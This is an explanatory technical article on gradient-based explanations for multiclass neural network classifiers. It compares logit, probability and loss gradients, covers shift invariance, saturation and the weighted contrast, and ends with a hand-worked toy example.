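# Explaining multiclass neural network predictions with the gradient of the loss, and what such explanations show of the learned representation

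## What it means to explain a multiclass prediction with a gradient

A gradient explanation of a neural network's prediction is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the input. Each number gives the rate at which the network's output would change if that feature changed slightly. In an image classifier the features are pixels, so the list can be displayed as an image, called a saliency map or heatmap. The method is old and requires little computation, since it needs only the derivatives that training software already calculates. According to the review of earlier work in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), gradient explanations remain widely used, though they are often noisy or unstable, and several critical studies have questioned their reliability. Part of the dispute is over what such a map should show. It can closely reflect the inner workings of a trained network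 and still miss the features on which the prediction depends.

### From the input to the class probabilities

A K-class classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, its activations, from the previous list. A layer often computes weighted sums and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations of a trained hidden layer, as a function of x, are the learned representation, f(x). If each layer receives only the previous layer's activations, the later layers depend on x only through f(x).

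The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer, p(x). From it the network computes one raw score per class, the logit:

z_k = w_k · p(x) + b_k

Here w_k is a list of learned weights for class k, b_k is a learned constant, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

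π_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "horse", for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The cross-entropy loss for a label y is L_y = −log π_y, where π_y is the probability the network gives to y. In the example it is 0.41 for "cat" and 2.41 for "horse". Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss on the true labels. After training, one can compute the loss for any label, including the predicted one, so an explanation based on the loss does not require knowing the true label.

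### Gradient, Jacobian and backpropagation

The gradient of a single number with respect to several inputs is the list of its partial derivatives. For example, the gradient of 3x₁ − x₂² at the point (1, 2) is (3, −4), so a small increase in x₁ raises the value by three times that increase, and a small increase in x₂ lowers it by about four times that increase.

A layer produces many numbers, so its derivatives form a table, called the Jacobian, with a row for each activation and a column for each input. For example, a layer with activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂ has a Jacobian with rows (1, 1) and (2, 1) at the point (x₁, x₂) = (1, 2).

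Backpropagation is the chain rule applied from the output backwards. If s = u² and u = 3x, then at x = 1 the derivative of s with respect to u is 6, that of u with respect to x is 3, and the product, 18, is the derivative of s with respect to x. In a network the same multiplication runs through all the layers. If s(x) is the chosen output, a logit or a loss, then

gradient of s at the input = (Jacobian of f at x)ᵀ × (gradient of s at f(x))

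where the raised T means that rows and columns swap places. So an input gradient has two ingredients: how the representation moves with the input, and how the output moves with the representation. Anyone who stops the backward pass at f(x) gets the second ingredient alone, which is an explanation in terms of hidden units.

One backward pass computes every entry of the gradient. The alternative is to change each feature slightly in turn and rerun the network, which Hechtlinger (2016) suggests in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* for models that have no convenient derivative. This takes two forward passes per feature, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, would need 301,056 passes.

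### How a gradient becomes an explanation

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case in which the answer is obvious. If the score of a class is just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance for that class. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but very near one particular image a linear approximation does well enough:

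s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + (gradient of s at x) · δ

The gradient plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. If its entry for a pixel is 0.8, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.008. The larger an entry's absolute value, the more a small change to that pixel moves the score. For their maps, Simonyan et al. took the absolute value of each entry and, in colour images, the largest value among the three colour channels.

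That step discards the sign, which shows the direction of the effect. A positive entry in a logit gradient means that raising the feature raises the class's score, whereas in a loss gradient it means that raising the feature raises the loss and so makes the label less probable.

Text needs one more step, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Hechtlinger used a network that replaced each word of a film review with a vector of 50 numbers, then classified the review as positive or negative. He differentiated with respect to those vectors and ranked the words by the length of their gradients. Most of the top phrases were what one would hope for, such as "fantastic film total", but in "ape was outstanding" the largest gradient fell on "ape". The network processed three words at a time, and Hechtlinger guessed that the two words after "ape" were responsible for its large gradient.

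### Sensitivity and attribution

The gradient measures sensitivity. People who ask for an explanation often want an attribution, which divides the output among the features in shares that add up to the whole. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less of a car, while attribution concerns what makes it a car in the first place. They score sensitivity by squaring each entry of the gradient. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output varies near the image and has no fixed relation to the output itself.

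Gradient times input, the simplest attribution, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its feature. Suppose the score is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 4. By sensitivity, the first feature matters four times as much as the second (2 against 0.5). By gradient times input, the second matters ten times as much as the first (2.0 against 0.2), and the two contributions add up to the score, 2.2. Both rankings are valid, because the first feature has a stronger effect per unit of change but a much smaller value in this input.

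The shares add up exactly to the output in any ReLU network without the constants b. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales the output by the same number, so the output changes at a constant rate along the straight line from zero to x, and that rate is the sum of the products. If the network has constants, as most do, the sum can differ from the output by any amount.

The gradient also depends on the units of the input. If pixels are stored on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every entry of the gradient shrinks by a factor of 255, while gradient times input stays the same. This is harmless when all features are pixels, but it makes gradient entries awkward to compare when one feature is an age and another an income.

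*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) draws the same distinction, calling the two kinds local and global attribution, where "global" means measured against a baseline such as a black image. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) keeps those names and sensibly advises comparing attributions only with others of the same kind.

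The loss gradient measures sensitivity, which *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) defines as the change in the loss that follows a small change in the input or in a layer's activations. The paper also points out that when there are many classes, an explanation of one class depends on the alternative. In its toy example, a network labels a photograph of a spoonbill. To explain why it is a spoonbill, one would point to the head and the round pink body. But flamingos are also pink and round, so to explain why it is a spoonbill and not a flamingo, one would point to the neck, which lacks the flamingo's S-shape. The loss depends on the other classes through softmax, while a single logit does not, so the choice of which quantity to differentiate partly determines which question the explanation answers.

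### Where saliency maps came from

The term "saliency" is older than modern image classifiers. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, defined the saliency of an input as the change in the training loss from removing that input. They trained small networks on brain scans from two tasks, with 64 scans per task from eight people scanned eight times each. The largest salient region for a task of rapid eye movements was the visual cortex, and the salient region for a finger-tapping task was the sensory-motor cortex, as a neurologist would expect. Computing saliency exactly would have required retraining the network once for each of 34,863 points in the brain, so they skipped the retraining and approximated the change in the loss with derivatives. First derivatives alone gave almost the same map as the direct calculation. However, they computed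 the loss over the whole training set, so the map described the model as a whole and did not explain any particular prediction.

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explains single predictions. For a classifier with several classes, its explanation is the derivative of the probability that the input does not belong to the predicted class. Up to a positive factor, this is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the predicted label. One demonstration used measurements of iris flowers, with *versicolor* as one class and *setosa* and *virginica* combined as the other. *Setosa* and *virginica* flowers shared a label but correctly received opposite explanations, because a *setosa* flower differed from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and a *virginica* flower by its larger ones.

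Simonyan and his colleagues applied the idea to large image networks in 2013, with 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes. They used their saliency maps to locate objects in that year's ImageNet localisation contest and reached an error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but it had trained on images with the objects' positions marked, while the network behind the saliency maps had seen only class labels. The maps evidently carried some information about where objects are. At about the same time, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a more hands-on form of sensitivity analysis, which involves covering part of the image and observing how the output changes. Three years later, Hechtlinger called the use of input derivatives for interpretation "seemingly trivial" but reported that he could find no earlier example of it, which suggests that the literature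 was scattered.

All of this work concerns which features matter. In *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) asked how an explanation relates to the activations inside the network. They treat an explanation function g as any function that maps an input and the model's output to an explanation, and they look for conditions that relate g to a representation f. Their worked example is multiclass networks with gradient explanations. They present the result as being about the gradient of the loss, but the theorem uses the gradient of the predicted class's logit.

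### Dependence, recovery and use

The claim that an explanation reflects what a network has learned can have at least three meanings, and evidence for one often does not support another.

*Dependence* means that the learned representation determines the explanation, so inputs with close representations get close explanations. Wolf and his co-authors call a representation f explainable if, whenever f(x₁) and f(x₂) lie within a distance ε of each other, the two explanations lie within some distance γ(ε) of each other. Their multiclass theorem concerns a weaker form of dependence that also requires the derivatives of f to be close.

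*Recovery* means going in the opposite direction, from the explanation alone back to the representation. Formally, this corresponds to a consistent representation, in which inputs whose explanations are within ε of each other have representations within β(ε) of each other. This condition is meaningful only if β(ε) approaches zero as ε does, in which case two inputs with identical explanations must have identical activations.

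Recovering what a network computed internally takes much more than recovering its label. Hechtlinger averaged the gradients of a second review classifier, which took as input only the presence or absence of each word, over 25,000 test reviews. Used as word weights, the averaged gradients reproduced the network's classification of 99.6% of those reviews. This recovers the network's decisions but doesn't show what its two hidden layers computed. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) builds on the claim that gradients averaged over many inputs encode the geometry of the learned weights. Even if that claim is right, it concerns the weights of the network as a whole, not the activations for any one input.

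*Use* means that the prediction relies on the features the explanation highlights. This has little to do with whether the picture looks reasonable. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the winning entry in PASCAL VOC, an image recognition contest, recognised horses by a copyright watermark that many of the horse photographs contained. A good explanation of that classifier highlights the watermark. A common test of saliency maps checks whether the brightest point lies on the object, so it would give this correct explanation a low score.

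Raw gradients of image networks tend to look like static. According to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), this noise comes at least partly from the network's architecture, including its ReLU layers. To that extent, the noise accurately reflects the jagged function the network computes, and smoothing the gradients makes the map easier to read but somewhat less accurate.

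The three senses differ even for a linear classifier. Its logit gradient for "horse" is the same list of weights for every photograph. Dependence holds trivially for inputs that share a predicted class, and the weights show which pixels the horse score relies on. Recovery fails completely because different horses all produce the same map.

A gradient can also fail to show that a network uses an input, even in a network with one hidden unit. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, includes the function s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Suppose s is the logit of one class, and the only other class has a constant logit of 0.5.

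| Input | Hidden activation | Logit s | Gradient of s | Recovery | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x between 0 and 1 | 1 − x | x | 1 | fails | holds |
| x above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | holds, trivially | fails |

Below x = 1, the gradient correctly marks x as a feature that matters, but it is 1 everywhere, so the activation can't be recovered from it. Above 1, the activation and the gradient are both always zero, so knowing one gives the other. Yet at x = 2 the gradient marks x as irrelevant, even though setting x to 0 would drop the logit from 1 to 0 and change the prediction to the rival class. Gradient times input and the loss gradient are also zero there, because small changes in x don't change any logit. The dependence holds within each row of the table but not between rows, since the activations just below and just above x = 1 are almost equal while the gradient jumps from 1 to 0.

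## Choosing between the gradient of the loss, the probability and the logit

Differentiating the logit, the probability or the loss can produce heatmaps that highlight different objects, even though a class with a high logit usually also has a high probability and a low cross-entropy loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that logit gradients are the more common choice in work on explanation, but it uses the negative log-probability to match the theory of training it builds on. Many people make the choice without noticing. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that classifiers written in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually output logits rather than probabilities, so standard tools end up explaining logits even with methods designed for probabilities.

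### The loss gradient as a contrast between classes

Take any label c, whether or not it is the predicted class. Writing out the softmax inside the loss gives

L_c = −log π_c = −z_c + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Differentiating the last term produces an average of all the logit gradients, and the weights in this average are the softmax probabilities. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input or a hidden layer,

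∇L_c = −∇z_c + Σ_j π_j ∇z_j

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive this identity in an appendix. Its sum runs over every class, including c itself, which has weight π_c. Collecting the two terms in ∇z_c gives

∇L_c = −(1 − π_c) ∇z_c + Σ_{k≠c} π_k ∇z_k

The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − π_c. Dividing each by that total turns them into weights α_k = π_k / (1 − π_c), which sum to 1, and the identity becomes

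∇L_c = −(1 − π_c) × (∇z_c − Σ_{k≠c} α_k ∇z_k)

The expression in the large brackets is the weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang proposed as an explanation in its own right. It is the logit gradient of c minus an average of the other classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. With the earlier probabilities of 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.09 for "horse", the contrast for "cat" gives the dog gradient a weight of 0.73 and the horse gradient a weight of 0.27. The effect of a furry texture that raises the cat and dog logits equally will therefore largely cancel out.

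The chain rule gives the other two gradients at once:

∇ log π_c = (1 − π_c) × weighted contrast

∇π_c = π_c (1 − π_c) × weighted contrast

At any given input, the gradients of the loss, the log-probability and the probability lie on the same line. The loss gradient points the opposite way from the other two, and the lengths differ. A saliency map that shows absolute values, rescaled so that the brightest pixel is white, looks the same for all three.

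The lengths matter when someone compares or averages gradients over several inputs. At π_c = 0.99 the factors for the loss and the probability are almost equal, 0.01 and 0.0099, but at π_c = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.0099. The loss gradient therefore shrinks only when the label's probability is close to 1, while the probability gradient also shrinks when it is close to 0.

The logit gradient generally points along a different line from the loss and probability gradients, which share one. All three share a line only if the rivals' average gradient is zero or parallel to the logit gradient.

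*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the words in a prompt by their importance for the next word, using the logit, the log-probability and the probability in turn, and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The ranking for the logit had a correlation of 0.57 with the one for the log-probability and 0.62 with the one for the probability. The correlation between the rankings for the log-probability and the probability was only 0.47, which is more surprising because plain gradients at a single input would have ranked the words identically for both. A method that combines gradients from several inputs could produce such a gap, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by π_c, which changes from one input to the next.

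### The case against logit gradients

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit of a trained network leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged at every input. Each logit gradient, however, changes from ∇z_k to ∇z_k + ∇g. The weighted contrast does not change, because its weights sum to 1 and ∇g cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret used this shift invariance to show that logit gradients can be almost anything, since g is arbitrary. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own" and advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients.

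Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that if increasing a feature raises all the logits at the same rate, the feature has no effect on any probability. A logit map will still highlight it, and the higher the rate, the brighter it appears. They add that training never compares a logit with a target value. Even loss functions that accept logits apply softmax first, so the network learns to get the probabilities right.

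The same concern applies to testing explanations. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) removes the words of a sentence in order of their ranked importance and records how a language model's probability for the target word changes. It uses the probability because a change in the target word's logit may be mostly a shift shared by all the logits in the vocabulary, which softmax cancels. The logit can fall while the probability rises.

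*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) demonstrates the argument with VGG19, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. Lerma and Lucas summed the activations at the upper left position of its last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which adds up a layer's activation maps, each weighted by its average gradient.

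The original network's logit-based heatmap for "soccer ball" highlighted the ball, while the altered network's highlighted the upper left corner. For the class "maze" in the same photograph, the original network's heatmap highlighted the lines painted on the grass, and the altered network's again highlighted the corner. The two networks give identical probabilities for every image, and their probability-based heatmaps were also the same.

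Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, so by the standard formula the added term should brighten every strongly active region, not just one corner. The implementation may partly explain why that exact corner is highlighted. Either way, it follows from the algebra that the logit map changes while the predictions stay the same.

Further training would not repair the altered network, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the added term is zero. A map can expose a horse classifier's reliance on a watermark, but the altered network's map highlights a corner because of a term that has no influence on the prediction. The map is therefore not evidence that the network uses the corner, even though the network has exactly the same hidden activations as the original.

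This problem may be less serious at the last layer of a network that nobody has tampered with. For any training example, the cross-entropy gradients for the class weights w_1, …, w_K add up to zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent therefore leaves the average of these weights at its initial value, which is close to zero when the weights are initialized randomly and there are many classes. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls the average closer still. The average logit then hardly varies with the input, so the logit gradient is roughly the gradient of the difference between z_c and the average logit. The predicted probabilities determine this difference.

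That makes the logit gradient less arbitrary than the shift argument implies, but it still differs from the gradient of the loss. A plain average over 1,000 classes gives a close rival such as "lynx" the same weight as "teapot", while the softmax may give "lynx" nearly all the weight. Srinivas and Fleuret offer a different explanation for why logit maps look sensible in practice, which is that the logits also act as a model of what images of each class look like.

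### Tests of the weighted contrast

Wang and Wang tested how much the difference matters on real images, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the tests with new code. Both papers compared the logit gradient with three contrasts. The weighted contrast is the one derived above, the mean contrast subtracts a plain average of the other classes, and the max contrast subtracts only the highest-scoring other class.

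One experiment used nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each image, the researchers moved every pixel slightly up or down, following the sign of its entry in the explanation, and measured the change in the logit, the probability and the accuracy. No pixel could move by more than 3×10⁻³ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy most. The logit gradient raised the logit without a matching rise in probability or accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern: the max contrast behaved like the weighted contrast, and the mean contrast behaved like the plain logit gradient.

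This result is almost guaranteed, because the weighted contrast has the same signs as the probability gradient, and for very small changes, following the sign of a quantity's gradient is the fastest way to raise that quantity. Eriksson and colleagues make a similar criticism of all the quantitative tests, since a score based on probability favours a method based on probability.

The masking test is more informative because it makes large changes to the image. It used a VGG-16 network tuned to recognise the birds in CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 species, many of them hard to tell apart. The researchers kept only images in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They computed a Grad-CAM map for a species and blurred all pixels except those with positive values. Then they measured the species' relative probability, which is its share of the top two species'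 combined probability.

In an example from Wang and Wang, the network assigned a probability of 0.731 to "northern fulmar" and 0.221 to "black-footed albatross". Blurring everything that the ordinary Grad-CAM map marked as evidence against the albatross should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 0.05. When the weighted contrast was used to choose what to blur, the probability rose to 0.835. The ordinary map had highlighted most of the bird, which is evidence for both species and slightly better evidence for the fulmar.

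The averages show the same thing. In the reproduction, the runner-up species began with a relative probability of 0.288. Keeping the pixels that favoured it raised this to 0.461 with the logit map and to 0.759 with the contrast map. The original figures were 0.290, 0.406 and 0.776.

The logit map does even worse in the reverse test, which keeps only the pixels that count against the runner-up and so should lower its relative probability. In the reproduction, the relative probability fell to 0.199 with the contrast map but rose to 0.402 with the logit map. In the original experiment, the pixels that the logit map marked against the runner-up raised its relative probability slightly more than the pixels marked in its favour, to 0.418 against 0.406. So when the runner-up was a close second, the sign of a logit-based Grad-CAM map gave almost no information about which pixels separated the two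 birds.

Several things did not reproduce:

- The heatmaps looked different. Eriksson and colleagues found much larger negative areas than the original pictures show, and their logit maps were mostly negative where Wang and Wang had described mostly positive ones. The original paper doesn't explain how it drew the maps, so the cause is unknown.
- The published instructions for the pixel-nudging experiment didn't work as written. The paper printed a limit of 10⁻³, and its authors confirmed only on request that they had used 3×10⁻³. The equation for keeping pixels within the limit was also wrong.

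The reproduction also tested the method on a vision transformer, which mixes information between distant patches of the image. Grad-CAM mostly gave nonsensical maps, with or without the contrast. A different method that follows the transformer's attention gave sensible maps, and the contrast added detail to them.

The contrast's advantage also depends on a second species having a substantial probability. When Eriksson and colleagues used only images in which the second species had a probability below 0.1, the top species started at a relative probability of 0.985. Keeping the pixels in its favour left it at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the contrast. The contrast kept some advantage for pixels that count against the top species, with a relative probability of 0.351 compared with 0.442 for the logit map. They suggest that the gradients of many unlikely classes cancel each other when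 averaged, which leaves little to subtract. They also found that a class's gradient tends to grow with its logit, so a dominant class's gradient outweighs the rest.

A theorem by Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, explains the bird results. Let E_k be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class k, before the final step that sets negative values to zero. The map for the probability of c is then

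π_c Σ_{k≠c} π_k (E_c − E_k)

The proof is short. Grad-CAM is linear in the gradient, so the relation that the softmax chain rule gives between gradients also holds between the maps. If E_c highlights an object from another class with high probability, subtracting that class's map removes the highlight. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer, but the probability map doesn't.

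The logit map is still useful for locating objects. Wang and Wang themselves found that it does this better than the probability map, which is better at showing what distinguishes the classes, so someone who wants to know where the bird is may prefer the logit.

### The case against loss gradients

The formula in Cai's theorem also implies that the probability map fades away as π_c approaches 1, because every other π_k approaches 0. Cai's example is a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, which the network ResNet-18 labels correctly with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The probability map fails to highlight the animal, though the logit map shows it clearly. This fading, called saturation, affects the loss gradient in the same way, through the factor 1 − π_c.

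In exact arithmetic, saturation would be harmless for a single image because rescaling would restore the map, but computers round. In the usual single precision, a probability within about 3×10⁻⁸ of 1 becomes exactly 1. The term in ∇z_c then disappears from the computed gradient, while the tiny terms for the other classes remain. Rescaling them gives a bright but wrong map, because it omits the contribution of the class being explained.

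Noise is a problem well before that point. Srinivas and Fleuret note that when the true loss gradient is near zero, small random effects left over from training can outweigh it. This is common in language models, because many next words are nearly certain. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for tracing a prediction back to the components of a language model, explains logits partly for this reason and partly because any approximation error at the softmax would spread backwards through the whole network.

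Srinivas and Fleuret object, on grounds unrelated to confidence, that two networks with practically the same losses can have completely different loss gradients. Adding a small, high-frequency term, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes the loss by at most ε but can change each entry of its gradient by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and each entry of the gradient by up to 10. Over D input features, the total change in the gradient can reach mεD, so it can be especially large for images with many pixels.

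The ripple argument is weaker than the shift argument but applies more broadly. Adding g(x) to all the logits changes nothing that a user of the classifier could observe, so a logit map that responds to it is responding to something irrelevant. The ripple does change the loss, and the gradient is the correct slope of the rippled function at that point, but it no longer predicts what happens when a pixel changes by a noticeable amount. A ripple in a logit would spoil the logit gradient just as badly, so the argument gives no reason to switch from the loss to the logit. It does give a reason to check any gradient against larger changes to the input.

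### Remedies

Lerma and Lucas suggest the log-probability, or log-softmax, as a third option beside the logit and the probability. It is the loss with its sign reversed, so it helps when the label is very unlikely but not when it is nearly certain. In their trials it made almost no visible difference to Grad-CAM, as expected when the gradients lie on the same line.

The gradient of the difference between two logits, z_c − z_k, doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit, and it doesn't vanish when the softmax saturates. It suits questions about two particular classes, but as a general explanation it leaves out the other classes. When the two most likely classes are each contrasted with the other, their maps are exact opposites. Wang and Wang show a photograph in which the bird's head supports both the most likely species, the groove-billed ani, and the third most likely, the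 shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast shows that the head supports the cowbird more strongly, which the max contrast misses because it leaves out the third species.

The log-odds, log(π_c / (1 − π_c)), compare class c with all its rivals at once. They equal z_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k), and their gradient is the weighted contrast without the factor 1 − π_c, which vanishes as the model becomes confident. Computing them from the logits in this form also avoids the rounding problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends the negative log-odds as a loss for tracing a language model's output to its training documents, where cross-entropy would suppress the signal from words the model predicts confidently. For a single image, this looks like the best of the simple remedies, since it changes only the size of the loss gradient and keeps its direction.

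Subtracting the average logit from each logit also removes any shift common to all of them, and the resulting gradient has the same direction as the mean contrast. In Wang and Wang's pictures, the mean contrast looks almost the same as the plain logit map. They attribute this to the other classes cancelling out and to the division by 199. One would also expect it if training had already made the average logit nearly constant. The subtraction protects the explanation against a tampered network but does little to separate closely competing classes.

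Cai's remedy is to add the logit back and differentiate z_c + log π_c. The log-probability shifts the map away from objects of competing classes when the prediction is uncertain, and when it is certain, the logit dominates and the map shows the axolotl again. Because the sum still contains the unnormalised logit, the alteration to VGG19 would distort this map too.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* mentions temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant before applying softmax. A constant above 1 makes the predicted probabilities less extreme and so delays saturation. It also makes the weights α_k more equal, so the explanation moves closer to the mean contrast.

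Integrated gradients, the best-known path-integral method, averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies each entry of the average by the total change in that feature, and the products add up to the total change in the output. This handles saturation inside the network as well as in the softmax. For example, the one-unit network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero gradient at x = 2, but integrating from 0 to 2 includes the region where the output rises, so x is correctly credited with the full increase of 1.

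When gradients are integrated along a path, the probability and the log-probability give different maps, because the factor between their gradients changes from point to point. The probability version gives most weight to points where the network is undecided. Lerma and Lucas found that the two scores gave visibly different maps for RSI Grad-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM that integrates along a path. They recommend probabilities for path methods generally, and logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that use a single gradient and are therefore affected by saturation.

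Experiments conflict on whether path methods work better with probabilities or logits. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) switched its path method from probabilities to logits and got worse results in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, with an average drop of 0.1287 in its main score, DiffID. It attributes the drop to saturated logits, which is odd because the softmax, not the logit, flattens out when the network is confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration methods did better on logits. The two papers used different tests, and neither settles which choice is better for path methods in general.

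A path integral can also divide a prediction among layers instead of pixels. *IG-Lens* (2026) keeps the softmax inside the integration path, which lets it divide the change in a transformer's output probability exactly among the layers. Earlier additive methods could divide only the logit. As with all path methods, each layer's share depends on the chosen starting point, and the calculation needs many backward passes.

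### Matching the quantity to the question

| Question | What to differentiate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which small changes would make the network more or less sure of class c in this image? | The loss or log-probability for c, or the log-odds if π_c is close to 1 | May not hold for larger changes |
| Why class c and not class k? | z_c − z_k | Ignores all other classes |
| Which features raise the score of class c, even if they also raise other scores? | The logit of c | Affected by any shift common to all logits |
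| Which features most affect the loss over a whole dataset? | The loss | Confident predictions count for almost nothing |
| Which features separate c from its rivals over a whole dataset, with confident predictions counted in full? | The log-odds of c | The size no longer shows the effect on the loss |
| How much did each feature add to the probability of c, starting from a blank image? | The probability of c, integrated along a path | Depends on the baseline and takes many backward passes |

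## Choosing the label and computing the gradient, with a worked example

A network small enough to calculate by hand is enough to go through the whole procedure. It has three input features, two hidden units and three classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which responds to fur

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5x₃), which responds to pointed ears

The class weights on (h₁, h₂) are (2, 1) for "cat", (2, −1) for "dog" and (−2, 0) for "car", with no added constants. Fur raises the cat and dog logits equally, while pointed ears raise the cat logit and lower the dog logit. The input is x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.2).

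### The procedure

1. Run the forward pass, with the network in evaluation mode so that dropout and batch statistics don't affect the result. Here h = (1, 0.5), the logits are 2.5, 1.5 and −2, and the probabilities are about 0.725, 0.267 and 0.008. The prediction is "cat".
2. Choose the label. To explain the prediction, use the predicted class.
3. Compute the loss, −log 0.725 = 0.321.
4. Run the backward pass. At the logits, the loss gradient is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the chosen label's entry: (−0.275, 0.267, 0.008). Multiplying each entry by its class's weights and adding up gives −0.275×2 + 0.267×2 − 0.008×2 = −0.032 for fur and −0.275 − 0.267 = −0.542 for ears. The Jacobian of the hidden layer has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −0.5), so the gradient at the input is (−0.032, −0.574, 0.271).
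5. Reverse the sign, so that positive entries mark features that support the label: (0.032, 0.574, −0.271).
6. Choose a scale. To display one map, divide by the largest absolute entry, which gives (0.06, 1, −0.47). To compare several inputs, divide by 1 − π_cat = 0.275 instead, which gives the gradient of the log-odds, (0.12, 2.09, −0.99).
7. Check one entry by finite differences. Raising x₂ to 0.61 gives a loss of 0.31566, and lowering it to 0.59 gives 0.32714. The difference divided by 0.02 is −0.574, as in step 4.

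The last step catches programming errors, such as a wrong label or a layer cut off from the backward pass. The change should be small enough not to switch any ReLU on or off, but large enough that rounding error doesn't hide the difference. A successful check is little evidence that the gradient is accurate for large changes. For example, if x₂ drops to 0, the gradient predicts a loss of about 0.67, but the actual loss is 0.79.

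| | Fur (h₁) | Ears (h₂) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Minus the loss gradient for "cat" | 0.032 | 0.542 | 0.032 | 0.574 | −0.271 |

Fur matters twice as much as pointed ears when measured by the logit gradient, but ears matter about 17 times as much as fur when measured by the loss gradient. Fur is good evidence against "car", but the network already gives "car" a probability of less than 1%, and fur does not help distinguish cat from dog because its effects on their logits cancel. The same cancellation almost removes x₁ from the loss-gradient explanation, since x₁ affects only the fur unit.

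### Two changes that leave the prediction alone

Suppose we add 5x₁ to every logit. The logits become 4.5, 3.5 and 0, and the probabilities stay the same. The cat logit gradient at the input changes from (2, 3, −0.5) to (7, 3, −0.5), so x₁ now looks like the most important feature. The loss gradient doesn't change, because the loss is shift-invariant.

Now suppose we multiply all the class weights by 10. The logits become 25, 15 and −20. The prediction is still "cat", but its probability rises to about 0.99995, and the negative loss gradient at the hidden layer falls from (0.032, 0.542) to about (0, 0.0009). The loss gradient has saturated because the probability is so close to 1. Pointed ears still separate cats from dogs, and their effect on the logits is ten times as strong, as the log-odds gradient of (0, 20) shows.

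### What changes with the label

The predicted class is the right label for explaining why the network made its prediction. For a misclassified input, the gradient computed with the true class instead shows which small changes to the input would make the correct answer more likely.

If the example input is really a dog, the negative loss gradient for "dog" is (0.032, −1.458) at the hidden layer, so the way to correct the mistake is to reduce the activation for pointed ears. At the input, the negative gradient is (0.032, −1.426, 0.729), so lowering x₂ or raising x₃ would help.

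You can't tell from the gradient whether changing the input could correct the prediction. In this network the cat logit minus the dog logit is 2h₂, and h₂ is never negative because it is the output of a ReLU. No input can make "dog" more likely than "cat", though the two can tie, so correcting the mistake would require different weights.

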